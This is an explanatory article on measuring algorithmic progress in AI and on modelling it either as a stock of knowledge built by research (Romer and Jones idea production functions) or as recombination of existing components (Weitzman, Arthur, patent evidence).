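# Algorithmic progress in AI as a stock of knowledge or as recombination of components

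## What algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in the methods for building AI systems, as distinct from more or better hardware. These methods include the design of the neural network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters during training, and the choice and cleaning of the data. With this year's methods, a developer can train a model to a given level of performance using less computation than last year's methods needed. Forecasters care about this reduction because it lets developers do more with the same hardware, and to project it forward they need some model of where it comes from. They can model progress as a stock of knowledge that research adds to, or as a series of new combinations of existing methods.

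### Terms and a worked example

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency, $A$, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capabilities. Researchers usually measure a language model's performance by its loss, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text.

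Suppose an old method reaches some loss with $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and a new method reaches the same loss with $10^{21}$. The new method needs a third of the compute, so $A$ has tripled. Its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance, is 3. A developer can use that gain to train an equally good model with less compute or a better model with the same compute. With the original $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, the new method produces a model as good as one the old method would need $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP to train, provided the gain is the same at both scales. Researchers call the product of $A$ and training compute "effective compute".

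A compute-equivalent gain describes a particular method, while $A$ describes the full set of methods that developers have at a given date. The set is made up of components, which are separable methods such as an optimiser (the rule for updating the network's parameters), a normalisation layer (which rescales the signals inside the network) or a data filter.

$A$ is a stock, meaning a quantity that has a level at each moment. The flow, $\dot{A}$, is the amount research adds to $A$ per unit of time, and the growth rate is the flow divided by the stock, $\dot{A}/A$. When the growth rate is steady and positive, the flow increases along with the stock. If $A$ starts at 1 and triples every year, it grows by 2 in the first year and by 6 in the second. Each year's research adds three times as much to $A$ as the previous year's, and a theory of progress has to account for that increase.

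Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If $Y = X^{0.5}$, the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$ is 0.5 at every value of $X$, and doubling $X$ raises $Y$ by about 41 per cent.

### From single thresholds to a fitted trend

The simplest way to measure $A$ is to fix a level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the training compute needed to match the loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year.

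The answer depends heavily on the performance level chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how long the compute requirement for image classification took to halve at several accuracy levels. The halving time was 7.7 months at 60 per cent accuracy, 5.4 months at 84 per cent and 0.67 months at 88 per cent. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains that early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute to match today's best, so almost the whole gain at a demanding threshold counts as algorithmic.

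Erdil and Besiroglu addressed this by fitting one statistical model across all performance levels at once. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to text, and their result became the standard historical estimate. They collected over 400 language models with published or newly run evaluations on three standard text datasets. About 231 of these, spanning 2012 to 2023, had the necessary data on loss, publication date, parameter count and amount of training data.

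Their starting point was a scaling law, an empirical formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow:

$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the amount of training data. $E$ is the loss that no amount of scale removes, and the other letters are constants. The exponent $\beta$ is an elasticity with its sign reversed: one per cent more data shrinks the data term by $\beta$ per cent. Ho and colleagues then let calendar time $Y$ inflate both inputs:

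$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{n(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y - Y_0)}$$

A parameter in a 2020 model is thus equivalent to more than one parameter in a 2015 model. This ratio grows exponentially at rate $n$ with the time between the models, and the corresponding ratio for data grows at rate $d$. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at rate $n + d$, which is the growth rate of $A$. The halving time is $\ln 2/(n + d)$.

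Ho and colleagues tried around 90 versions of this equation and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, required compute halved every 6.1 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. Pooling the estimates from the different versions gave 7.5 months and a much wider interval. The abstract rounds this to a halving about every 8 months, with a 90 per cent interval of around 2 to 22 months. At 8 months per halving, required compute falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually quoted as 3. The interval for that annual factor, which is quoted much less often, is roughly 1.5 to 64.

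Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms had the same effect as using about 22,000 times more compute. Physical compute grew by a factor of about a million over the same years, so hardware and spending account for slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues treat the 22,000 figure with caution. No pair of models in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, and the calculation ignores the possibility that the size of a gain depends on how much compute a developer uses.

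The estimate covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later additions such as prompting a model to reason step by step. It cannot separate improvements in how models use data from improvements in the data itself. It also provides little information about individual components, but the transformer, the 2017 network design that underlies current language models, had a large enough effect that Ho and colleagues attempted a separate estimate in their March 2024 preprint. They put its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of progress at the average pace.

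### Selection bias

Developers in the same year use different algorithms, but the fitted equation assumes they all use the same ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute needed for a given capability differs between developers by up to a factor of 61, compared with a factor of 7.5 from shared improvement over time.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows how developers' choices can bias the estimated rate of progress in either direction. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example from small experiments. If those with the best algorithms also use the most data, the regression attributes gains from the algorithms to data, and the estimated $\beta$ is too high. The estimated rate of progress is then too low, because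 it is the fitted effect of time divided by $\beta$. If good algorithms instead let developers use less data, $\beta$ is too low and the estimated rate is too high. Both are plausible, and Whitfill does not claim to know which dominates.

Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a $\beta$ of around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives around 0.04. Taken at face value, the gap means that the fit overstates progress about ninefold. Applying that correction crudely to the whole trend, by dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine, would reduce a tripling each year to growth of about 13 per cent a year. That is well below the bottom of the published interval, which reflects noise in the data and the choice of equation but does not allow for this kind of bias. Whitfill calls the comparison a first pass, and the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues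 attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates and a true rate of 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between data and hidden algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. These values depend on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume, so they can't be used to correct the rate, but they show that a moderate correlation in either direction can change the estimate by a factor of two or more. Experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random would remove this bias.

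### Later estimates and what they measure

Estimates since 2024 are mostly higher than earlier ones, but they measure different things. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) replaces loss with a single capability scale, built by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, surveys the published figures and ends with his own best guess for progress across all of training, including post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing result falls.

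| Source | What it measures | Growth of $A$ per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | about 3x (1.5x to 64x) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training needed for GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | about 2.5x |
| Whitfill and others (2025), as listed by Cunningham and colleagues | "Entire stack" | 3.5x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, as listed by Epoch AI | Compute for a fixed score on the stitched scale | 6x (2x to 50x) |
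| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, all training compute | 10x (2x to 50x) |
| MIRI | Compute to catch up with an existing capability level, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

The two whole-stack figures deserve less weight than their label suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list 3.5x and 10x as covering everything from pre-training to post-training. Epoch AI's survey lists what appears to be the same 2025 study behind the 3.5x figure, but gives it as 3x and classes it as "mostly pre-training", because developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to fit a trend to it. The 10x is Ho's informed best guess from the essay, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x, and Ho says it might change from day to day. Ho also grants that Whitfill's objection to the 2024 paper, on which Ho was joint first author, may be devastating.

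MIRI also uses capability thresholds. For each level on a public index, it finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The median slope across levels is 16x a year, and a weighted average, with weights the analyst chose by judgement, is about 60x. Each line rests on a handful of points, so its slope can be badly wrong. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. Annualised, that is $5^{12}$, or some 240 million times a year. MIRI expects 20x for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 200x.

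Even a perfectly measured catch-up rate would measure something different from the 3x. Once a strong model exists, others can train a small model on its outputs, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97 per cent of its parent model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the parent. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing capabilities, but it doesn't let anyone reach new ones with the same compute. A catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon a second developer can match the first, but not for projecting the frontier.

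The evidence therefore supports an estimate little more precise than "several times a year", and this uncertainty affects forecasts of AI progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress with no growth in hardware or human staff. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Acceleration occurred in none of the simulation runs with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85 per cent of the runs with the fastest fifth.

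### What a time trend leaves out

Many forecasts simply extend the trend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for instance, multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and rounds the product down to a tenfold annual growth in effective compute. This calculation works as long as the algorithmic factor stays at 3.

The fitted equation can't be used to predict whether it will, because the only thing that raises $N_{\text{eff}}$ and $D_{\text{eff}}$ for a given model is the date. The equation predicts the same $A$ next year whether the number of researchers doubles or falls to zero. This did little harm in describing 2012 to 2023, when training compute and algorithms were improving together, but their joint improvement also makes it hard to tell which was driving the other. A forecast for a period in which AI systems take over research,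 chip supply stalls, or the easy improvements run out has to include how the flow $\dot{A}$ responds.

Explaining algorithmic progress requires an equation with its causes on the right-hand side. If progress is an accumulating stock of knowledge, the causes are research effort and existing knowledge, and the key parameters are the elasticities of the flow of new knowledge with respect to each. If progress is recombination, it also depends on the supply of components, how many of their combinations are untried, and how many of those are useful.

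## The case for a stock of knowledge built by research

An idea production function is an equation that expresses the rate at which researchers produce new knowledge as a function of research effort and the stock of existing knowledge. Economists developed it to explain why whole economies grow, and AI forecasters have adopted it with few changes.

### Romer's equation

*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) starts from the fact that knowledge, unlike most goods, is nonrival, meaning that one person's use of it doesn't prevent another's. Any number of factories can use the same design at once, whereas each needs its own machines. In Romer's example, a company spends 10,000 hours of engineering on the design of a 20-megabyte disk drive. A second factory and workforce would double the storage it produces without any new design work. If the company also doubled the design time to 20,000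 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, it would have doubled every input and tripled its output. A training method for neural networks is also nonrival, because once one team has found it, every team that knows about it can use it in every later training run.

In Romer's model $A$ is the number of designs for new capital goods, and researchers produce new designs with free access to all the old ones:

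$$\dot{A} = \delta H_A A$$

$H_A$ is the human capital employed in research (roughly, researchers weighted by their education and training) and $\delta$ is a constant. $A$ appears on the right because existing knowledge makes researchers more productive. An engineer today may have no more schooling than one a century ago, but can use the solutions to design problems that others have found since.

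Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate of $\delta H_A$. A fixed number of researchers therefore produces exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate permanently. This result depends on $A$ having an exponent of exactly one, and Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the exponent partly for convenience and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

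### Jones's correction

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised economies contradict the predicted link between the amount of research and the growth rate. The number of scientists and engineers in American research and development had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no matching rise in growth. Jones kept Romer's framework but let the exponents differ from one. In the notation common in work on AI, the function is

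$$\dot{A} = k L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $k$ is a constant. Romer's equation is the case $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0$. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting this function, notes that researchers have since applied it to individual technologies, including computer hardware, agriculture and medicine.

The exponent $\lambda$ is the elasticity of new knowledge with respect to the number of researchers working at the same time. At $\lambda = 1$, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new knowledge. Those who expect a lower value usually cite duplication. If two laboratories independently develop the same data filter, the field gains only one filter from the work of both.

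The exponent on $A$, $1-\beta$, is the net result of two opposing effects described in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004). Past discoveries make researchers more productive (standing on shoulders), but if the easiest ideas are found first, each discovery makes the next one harder (fishing out). If $\beta$ is above one, fishing out dominates and each researcher adds less to $A$ as $A$ rises. If $\beta$ is between zero and one, each researcher adds more to $A$ as $A$ rises, but the increase is less than proportional to $A$, so the growth rate still falls unless effort rises. When economists say that ideas are getting harder to find, they often mean that the same research effort produces a lower growth rate.

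### The steady path

Dividing the function by $A$ gives the growth rate, $g_A = \dot{A}/A$:

$$g_A = k L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

More researchers raise the growth rate, and a larger stock lowers it. Taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to time shows how these two forces balance:

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_L - \beta g_A$$

Here $g_L$ is the growth rate of $L$. On a steady path $g_A$ is constant, so the left-hand side is zero and

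$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_L$$

Algorithmic efficiency thus grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of research effort, where $\lambda/\beta$ is the returns to research, $r$. This growth path is stable if $\beta$ is positive and effort grows steadily. If $A$ grows faster than this rate, the right-hand side of the previous equation is negative and growth slows; if $A$ grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

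If, for illustration, $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.83$, then $r$ is about 1.2. A tenfold rise in $A$ shrinks the term $A^{-\beta}$ by a factor of $10^{0.83}$, or about 6.8, so keeping the same growth rate takes about 6.8 times the effort. If effort stays constant, the growth rate falls to about 15 per cent of its earlier level. If duplication lowers $\lambda$ to 0.5 and $\beta$ is unchanged, keeping the same growth rate after a tenfold rise in $A$ takes about 46 times the effort.

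The long-run growth rate of $A$ depends on how fast effort grows, and the amount of effort affects only the level of $A$. With the illustrative values, effort that grows 2.5-fold a year keeps $A$ tripling every year. Suppose effort also doubles overnight and then resumes its old growth. The growth rate of $A$ doubles at once, but it is only 25 per cent above its old value after one year and 9 per cent above it after two. $A$ ends up 2.3 times as high as it would otherwise have been. Jones concluded from this that a whole economy's long-run growth depends on population growth, which limits how fast the number of researchers can rise. AI developers have expanded their staff and computing power much faster than any population grows, but they cannot do so indefinitely.

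### Three regimes when outside inputs stop growing

Cunningham and colleagues classify the possible futures by how $A$ would grow if all outside inputs stayed fixed. This depends on the elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$, which is $1-\beta$ in Jones's function. If the elasticity is below one, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. If it equals one, growth stays exponential. If it is above one, the growth rate rises with $A$, producing a self-sustaining acceleration. The table applies Jones's function to a field in which $A$ is growing threefold a year when the inputs become fixed.

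| Elasticity of $\dot{A}$ with respect to $A$ | Regime | Growth of $A$ in the first, second and third year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.17 | Growth fades | 2.2x, 1.6x, 1.4x |
| 1 | Growth stays exponential | 3x, 3x, 3x |
| 1.2 | Growth accelerates | 3.5x, 5.2x, 12x |

In the fading regime, $A$ rises without limit, but each tenfold increase takes longer than the last. A long record of exponential growth is compatible with this regime if effort grew throughout, so the record alone can't show which regime a field is in. With fixed inputs, growth is exponential only if the elasticity is exactly one, and any other value leads to one of the other two regimes.

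In the bottom row of the table, $A$ reaches infinity after about four and a half years. No real technology can do that, so the elasticity has to fall at some point. Cunningham and colleagues expect elasticities to change over time and note that an acceleration could be temporary. They also report that the elasticity is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI find no acceleration from this loop alone. If AI systems do part of the research, a higher $A$ also increases research effort, which adds a second feedback loop.

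### From researchers to research effort

AI research depends on hardware as well as people. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, observed that faster hardware speeds up algorithmic progress indirectly, because researchers can run more, and more varied, experiments in the same time. He argued that a model of AI progress should include hardware as an explicit variable, and a measure of human effort such as quality-adjusted years of research.

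Cunningham and colleagues put these inputs into a single quantity, research effort $R$, which takes the place of $L$. It combines human researchers, experimental compute (computation spent on testing ideas) and AI labour, which they measure by the compute that runs AI systems on research tasks. To combine them, they assume that companies buy the cheapest mix of inputs for a given amount of research effort. An input's share of spending then equals the elasticity of $R$ with respect to that input, and the growth of $R$ is a weighted average:

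$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

where $S_i$ is the spending share of input $i$ and $g_i$ its growth rate. Suppose a company spends 40 per cent of its research budget on people and 60 per cent on experimental compute. If its staff doubles in a year and its compute triples, $R$ grows by a factor of about 2.55. If companies misjudge what their inputs are worth, the shares reflect those misjudgements.

Using a single $R$ also assumes that all inputs interact with existing knowledge in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this assumption when they use the history of human research to predict the effect of AI labour. The assumption would fail if, for example, AI systems were good at finding small adjustments but poor at finding new network designs, because the two kinds of improvement could become harder to find at different rates.

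The spending shares describe small changes in the mix of inputs. When one input grows far more than the others, the result depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Economists often represent this with

$$R = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

where $L$ is now all labour, human and artificial, and $E$ is experimental compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Inputs are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above one and complements when it is below one.

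Suppose labour and experimental compute both start at 1, and labour then rises 100-fold while compute stays the same. Research effort rises about 30-fold if $\sigma = 2$ and tenfold in the borderline case of $\sigma = 1$. If $\sigma = 0.5$, it less than doubles, and more labour can't take it past 2, because researchers add almost nothing without the compute to test their ideas.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call a function with complementary inputs a "weak link" production function. They apply it to the tasks that make up an economy, where essential tasks that are hard to improve limit growth. They argue that the same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

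Many arguments about rapid AI progress depend on this distinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the growth of global research effort at under 5 per cent a year and estimates that the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. If AI and human labour add together, the total will grow at close to the AI rate once AI contributes the larger share. Adding them treats them as perfect substitutes. That may be reasonable for thinking, but research also needs experiments, and the paper predicts slower progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. The corresponding constraint in AI research is experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate how well labour can replace that compute, which they describe as inconclusive.

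### Why forecasters use this model

The model is appealing partly because it needs few parameters and little data. Apart from the constant $k$, it has two parameters, and on a steady path a forecaster needs only their ratio. That ratio equals $g_A/g_R$, so the forecaster can estimate it from two growth rates. Companies can count the inputs, which are staff, chips and money. Where the quantities are unavailable, subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of research spending gives the same $g_R$.

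The model also predicts what happens when inputs change, which a fitted time trend cannot do. If research budgets freeze while $A$ is tripling every year, Jones's function with the illustrative values implies that $A$ grows 2.2-fold in the first year after the freeze and 1.6-fold in the second. These numbers may be wrong, but critics can dispute a particular parameter or input.

There is also precedent in other industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth into the number of researchers and their productivity, meaning the growth rate per researcher. Across a range of industries, products and firms, they found research effort rising substantially and productivity falling sharply. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain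 as in the early 1970s.

An 18-fold increase in effort is mild by the standard of the worked example. Chip density rises about two-million-fold in 42 years if it doubles every two years. With $\lambda = 1$, Jones's function matches both that rise and the 18-fold increase in effort if $\beta$ is about 0.2. With $\beta = 0.83$, the same rise in density would have taken about 180,000 times the effort.

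Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on an earlier version of the study, objects to treating exponential growth as the baseline. Chips are tens of millions of times denser than they were in 1970, so it is not surprising that doubling the density again takes more people. In the commentary's view, exponential models aren't the right default just because they are easy to write down.

The objection is fair when applied to the word "harder", since each researcher now adds far more transistors per chip than in 1970. It is a weaker objection to using the model for AI. Algorithmic efficiency multiplies training compute, so forecasters need to know its proportional growth. But the value of $\beta$ does depend on how progress is measured. Measuring it by the square of $A$ would halve $\beta$ and double $r$. The evidence from chips and crops therefore supports the form of the equation,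 but forecasters need separate estimates of its parameters for AI.

### What a single number hides

The main objection to the model is that $A$ contains no information about what researchers discovered. A field could reach the same value through one large discovery or a hundred small ones, and the model would predict the same future for it. $A$ also leaves out which components are in use, which of them work together, and how much each can still improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level programs that run on a chip. If these already achieve 50 per cent efficiency, further work can at most double it, while some other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. Two fields with equal $A$ have very different prospects if most methods in one of them are near their limit.

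Romer's version of the model gave $A$ a concrete meaning, because it counted designs. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumed that each capital good contributes to output independently of the others, so no new design can make an old one obsolete or more valuable. He left complementary designs to future work. For AI, researchers infer $A$ from the performance of trained models, so a unit of $A$ does not correspond to any particular number of ideas. The parameter $\beta$ therefore combines how scarce the remaining ideas are, how much each one contributes and how well it fits with the rest. If any of these changes, $\beta$ may change too, and the function cannot be used to predict when.

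Defenders can reply that aggregates often behave regularly even when their parts do not. Romer accepted that discoveries are indivisible and uncertain, and that this matters in individual cases and over short periods, but he judged that it was not crucial to a first analysis of technological change as a whole. This is right when growth comes from many independent improvements. If a year's growth in $\ln A$ is the sum of 100 independent improvements, each with the same mean and a standard deviation equal to that mean, the standard deviation of the total is only 10 per cent of its mean. With four such improvements, it is 50 per cent.

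The reply therefore works if many discoveries contribute and none dominates. At least one discovery, the transformer, fits this poorly, since Ho and colleagues estimated that it was worth nearly two years of average progress. A discovery that large matters less to a ten-year forecast than to a two-year one. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical rate smooth enough to make a steady path a reasonable benchmark, though they don't expect it to hold if AI systems begin to accelerate research. Some of the apparent smoothness comes from how researchers measure progress. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes a single exponential rate from 2012 to 2023, so it could not have shown whether progress was faster in some years than in others.

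Averaging also requires the discoveries to be reasonably independent. If one new component makes many others more useful, large gains will tend to arrive together, and having more discoveries will do less to smooth the total.

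## The case for recombination of existing components

On the recombination view, researchers make most new methods by combining existing ones, and each success becomes a component for later work. The single quantity $A$ leaves out which components a field has and which of them anyone has tried together, and the recombination view starts from these details. The view is also older than the idea production function. In 1934, Joseph Schumpeter identified innovation with "new combinations" of means of production, as Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci note in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

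### How fast combinations multiply

Ten components can form $10 \times 9/2 = 45$ pairs. If a method can use any number of the components, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible subsets, because each component is either included or left out. Twenty components give 190 pairs and 1,048,576 subsets. In general, $M$ components give $M(M-1)/2$ pairs and $2^M$ subsets, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs and squares the number of subsets.

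Romer's 1990 model counted designs but did not include how they fit together. In 1993 he took up the arithmetic of combinations. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) reports his example of a children's chemistry set, whose ingredients allow more distinct combinations than there are atoms in the universe. If only the choice of ingredients counts, and not their order or proportions, the set would need about 266 ingredients.

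Romer gave a more detailed version in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. A chemist picks four of about a hundred elements and mixes them in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10, with the smallest always 1. Romer arrives at 330 billion recipes, which would take the world's laboratories nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. The figure is too high because it treats each ordering of the same four elements as a new choice, and so counts every recipe 24 times. The corrected total is about 14 billion recipes and 38,000 years of testing. This is still large enough to support Romer's point that people underestimate how much remains to be found because they add possibilities that in fact multiply.

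The same arithmetic applies to training methods. Suppose that testing one combination takes a small training run of $10^{19}$ FLOP. Testing all the pairs of 20 components then takes $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. Testing all the subsets takes about $10^{25}$ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train a leading model in 2023. Ten more components would multiply the compute needed for the pairs by 2.3 and for the subsets by 1,024. These figures understate the problem, since the same components can be connected in different ways and used with different settings.

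### Technologies built from technologies

The economist Brian Arthur turned the idea into a general account of technology in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). Arthur holds that every technology is a combination of components, and that each component is itself a technology. A jet engine contains a compressor, which in turn contains blades and bearings that engineers also had to invent. This hierarchy ends in natural phenomena that people have learned to use, such as the expansion of a heated gas. Arthur's account therefore allows for real novelty, because putting a new phenomenon to use adds a component that no combination of the old ones could have supplied.

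Arthur and Wolfgang Polak had already tested the process in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006). Their program started with one elementary logic circuit, wired copies together at random, and kept any result that met a need on a fixed list. Each circuit it kept became a building block for later ones. The program found circuits as complicated as an adder for two eight-digit binary numbers. Such an adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, and there are about $10^{177{,}554}$ possible functions of that size, so drawing complete circuits at random would never have found it. The program could reach the adder because simpler circuits had met other needs on the list and become building blocks.

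### Weitzman's model

Martin Weitzman built an economic growth model around the same feedback. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate it compactly, and the version here follows theirs with $M$ for the number of useful ideas, or components. Each round begins with the pairs that the latest additions to the pool have made possible:

$$H_t = \frac{M_t(M_t-1)}{2} - \frac{M_{t-1}(M_{t-1}-1)}{2}$$

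Researchers have a budget $B_t$, which they spread evenly over these $H_t$ pairs. The probability that a pair turns out to be useful, $\pi$, depends on the spending per pair. It is zero if they spend nothing, rises with spending at a diminishing rate, and never exceeds one. The successes join the pool:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t + H_t\,\pi\!\left(\frac{B_t}{H_t}\right)$$

The next round then starts with a larger pool and a new set of untested pairs.

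*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial innovation, uses a simplified example with 100 initial ideas, in which 1 per cent of all pairs prove useful after testing. The table follows that example and rounds fractions down.

| Round | Components at the start | Untested pairs | Successes if researchers test every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
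| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The pool grows by about half in each of the first few rounds, much like exponential growth, but in round 6 it grows more than ninefold.

But tests cost money, and the essay supposes a price of \$1 million each. The entire output of the United States in 2020, \$21 trillion, would then pay for 21 million tests a year. That is more than ten times what round 6 needs, but only about a seventh of what round 7 needs, so round 7 yields 210,000 new components instead of 1.5 million. If the budget stays the same, round 8 yields another 210,000, even though researchers now have about 26 billion new pairs to choose from. At this point, the number of new components rises in proportion to the budget and no longer depends on the number of available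 pairs.

Weitzman's equation has the same property. As $H$ grows and $B$ stays fixed, spending per pair shrinks towards zero, and the number of successes approaches $\pi'(0)B$, which does not depend on the number of pairs. Here $\pi'(0)$ is the increase in the probability of success per unit of spending on a pair that has received almost none. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, therefore places the ultimate limit to growth in "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form".

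Growth stays exponential in his model only because the research budget grows too. He assumes that the economy spends a constant share of its output on research, and output rises with the number of useful ideas. Tsur and Zemel instead solved for the best level of research spending and found that a constant share is best in the long run for economies that keep growing. An economy that starts with too little capital stops growing, however many combinations remain untried, because research is not worth its cost.

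In AI research, the capacity to process combinations consists of researchers and experimental compute. A model based on Weitzman's argument therefore still includes the research effort $R$ of the previous model, but effort now matters because it determines how many of the available combinations researchers test.

### Most combinations are worthless

Jones recounts that when Romer presented these calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly agreed that the number of combinations was huge but asked whether most of them weren't like chicken ice cream. The table already assumes that 99 per cent of pairs are useless and still produces an explosion, so whether this objection defeats the argument depends on how low the success rate is.

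A new component can pair with each of the $M$ components already in the pool. If a share $p$ of pairs work, each new component leads to about $pM$ further successes. If $pM$ is above one, each generation of new components is larger than the last; if it is below one, the generations shrink and the process dies out. When $p$ is 1 per cent, the threshold is a pool of about 100, the starting size in the example. When $p$ is 0.1 per cent, the same pool would produce five or six new components and then run out of untested pairs, with money left over. Akerlof's objection is therefore decisive for a small pool with a low success rate, but much weaker for a large pool.

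The calculation treats $p$ as constant, but it may not be. The essay points out that combining ideas might get harder when they are already elaborate combinations. Growth can then halt, or it can become explosive if combining gets easier instead. Jones gives each combination its own productivity rather than classing it as useful or useless, which leads to a different explanation of steady growth.

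Researchers also don't draw pairs at random. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom the essay quotes, believed that sterile combinations never enter an inventor's mind. This kind of judgement, or an AI system that ranks candidates, raises the success rate among the combinations researchers test, but it may also keep them close to what they know. Bazzichi and colleagues model this choice by assigning each pair of ideas a distance, where more distant ideas are harder to combine but bring a larger gain if they succeed. In support, they cite Fleming's 2001 study of patents, which found that inventors who experimented with new components and new combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but with more variable results. But Bazzichi and colleagues also report that Kaplan and Vakili (2015) traced the patents that opened new topics to local search, and associated broad recombination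 with economic value.

### Evidence from patents

Patents provide the longest record of recombination. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office label each patent with codes for the technologies it involves, so researchers can look for sets of codes that no earlier patent had. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas (2013) did this for American patents from the nineteenth century onwards. Jones calls their work the best evidence to date and reports that the share of patents based on a novel combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades. Over 80 per cent of all the technologies ever developed still appear in new patents, so components evidently remain in use for a very long time, as the model requires.

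Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied the codes on American patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that the introduction of new codes had slowed sharply while inventors kept producing new combinations of existing ones. The split between new combinations and refinements of old ones was roughly constant, whereas Akcigit and colleagues saw a large rise.

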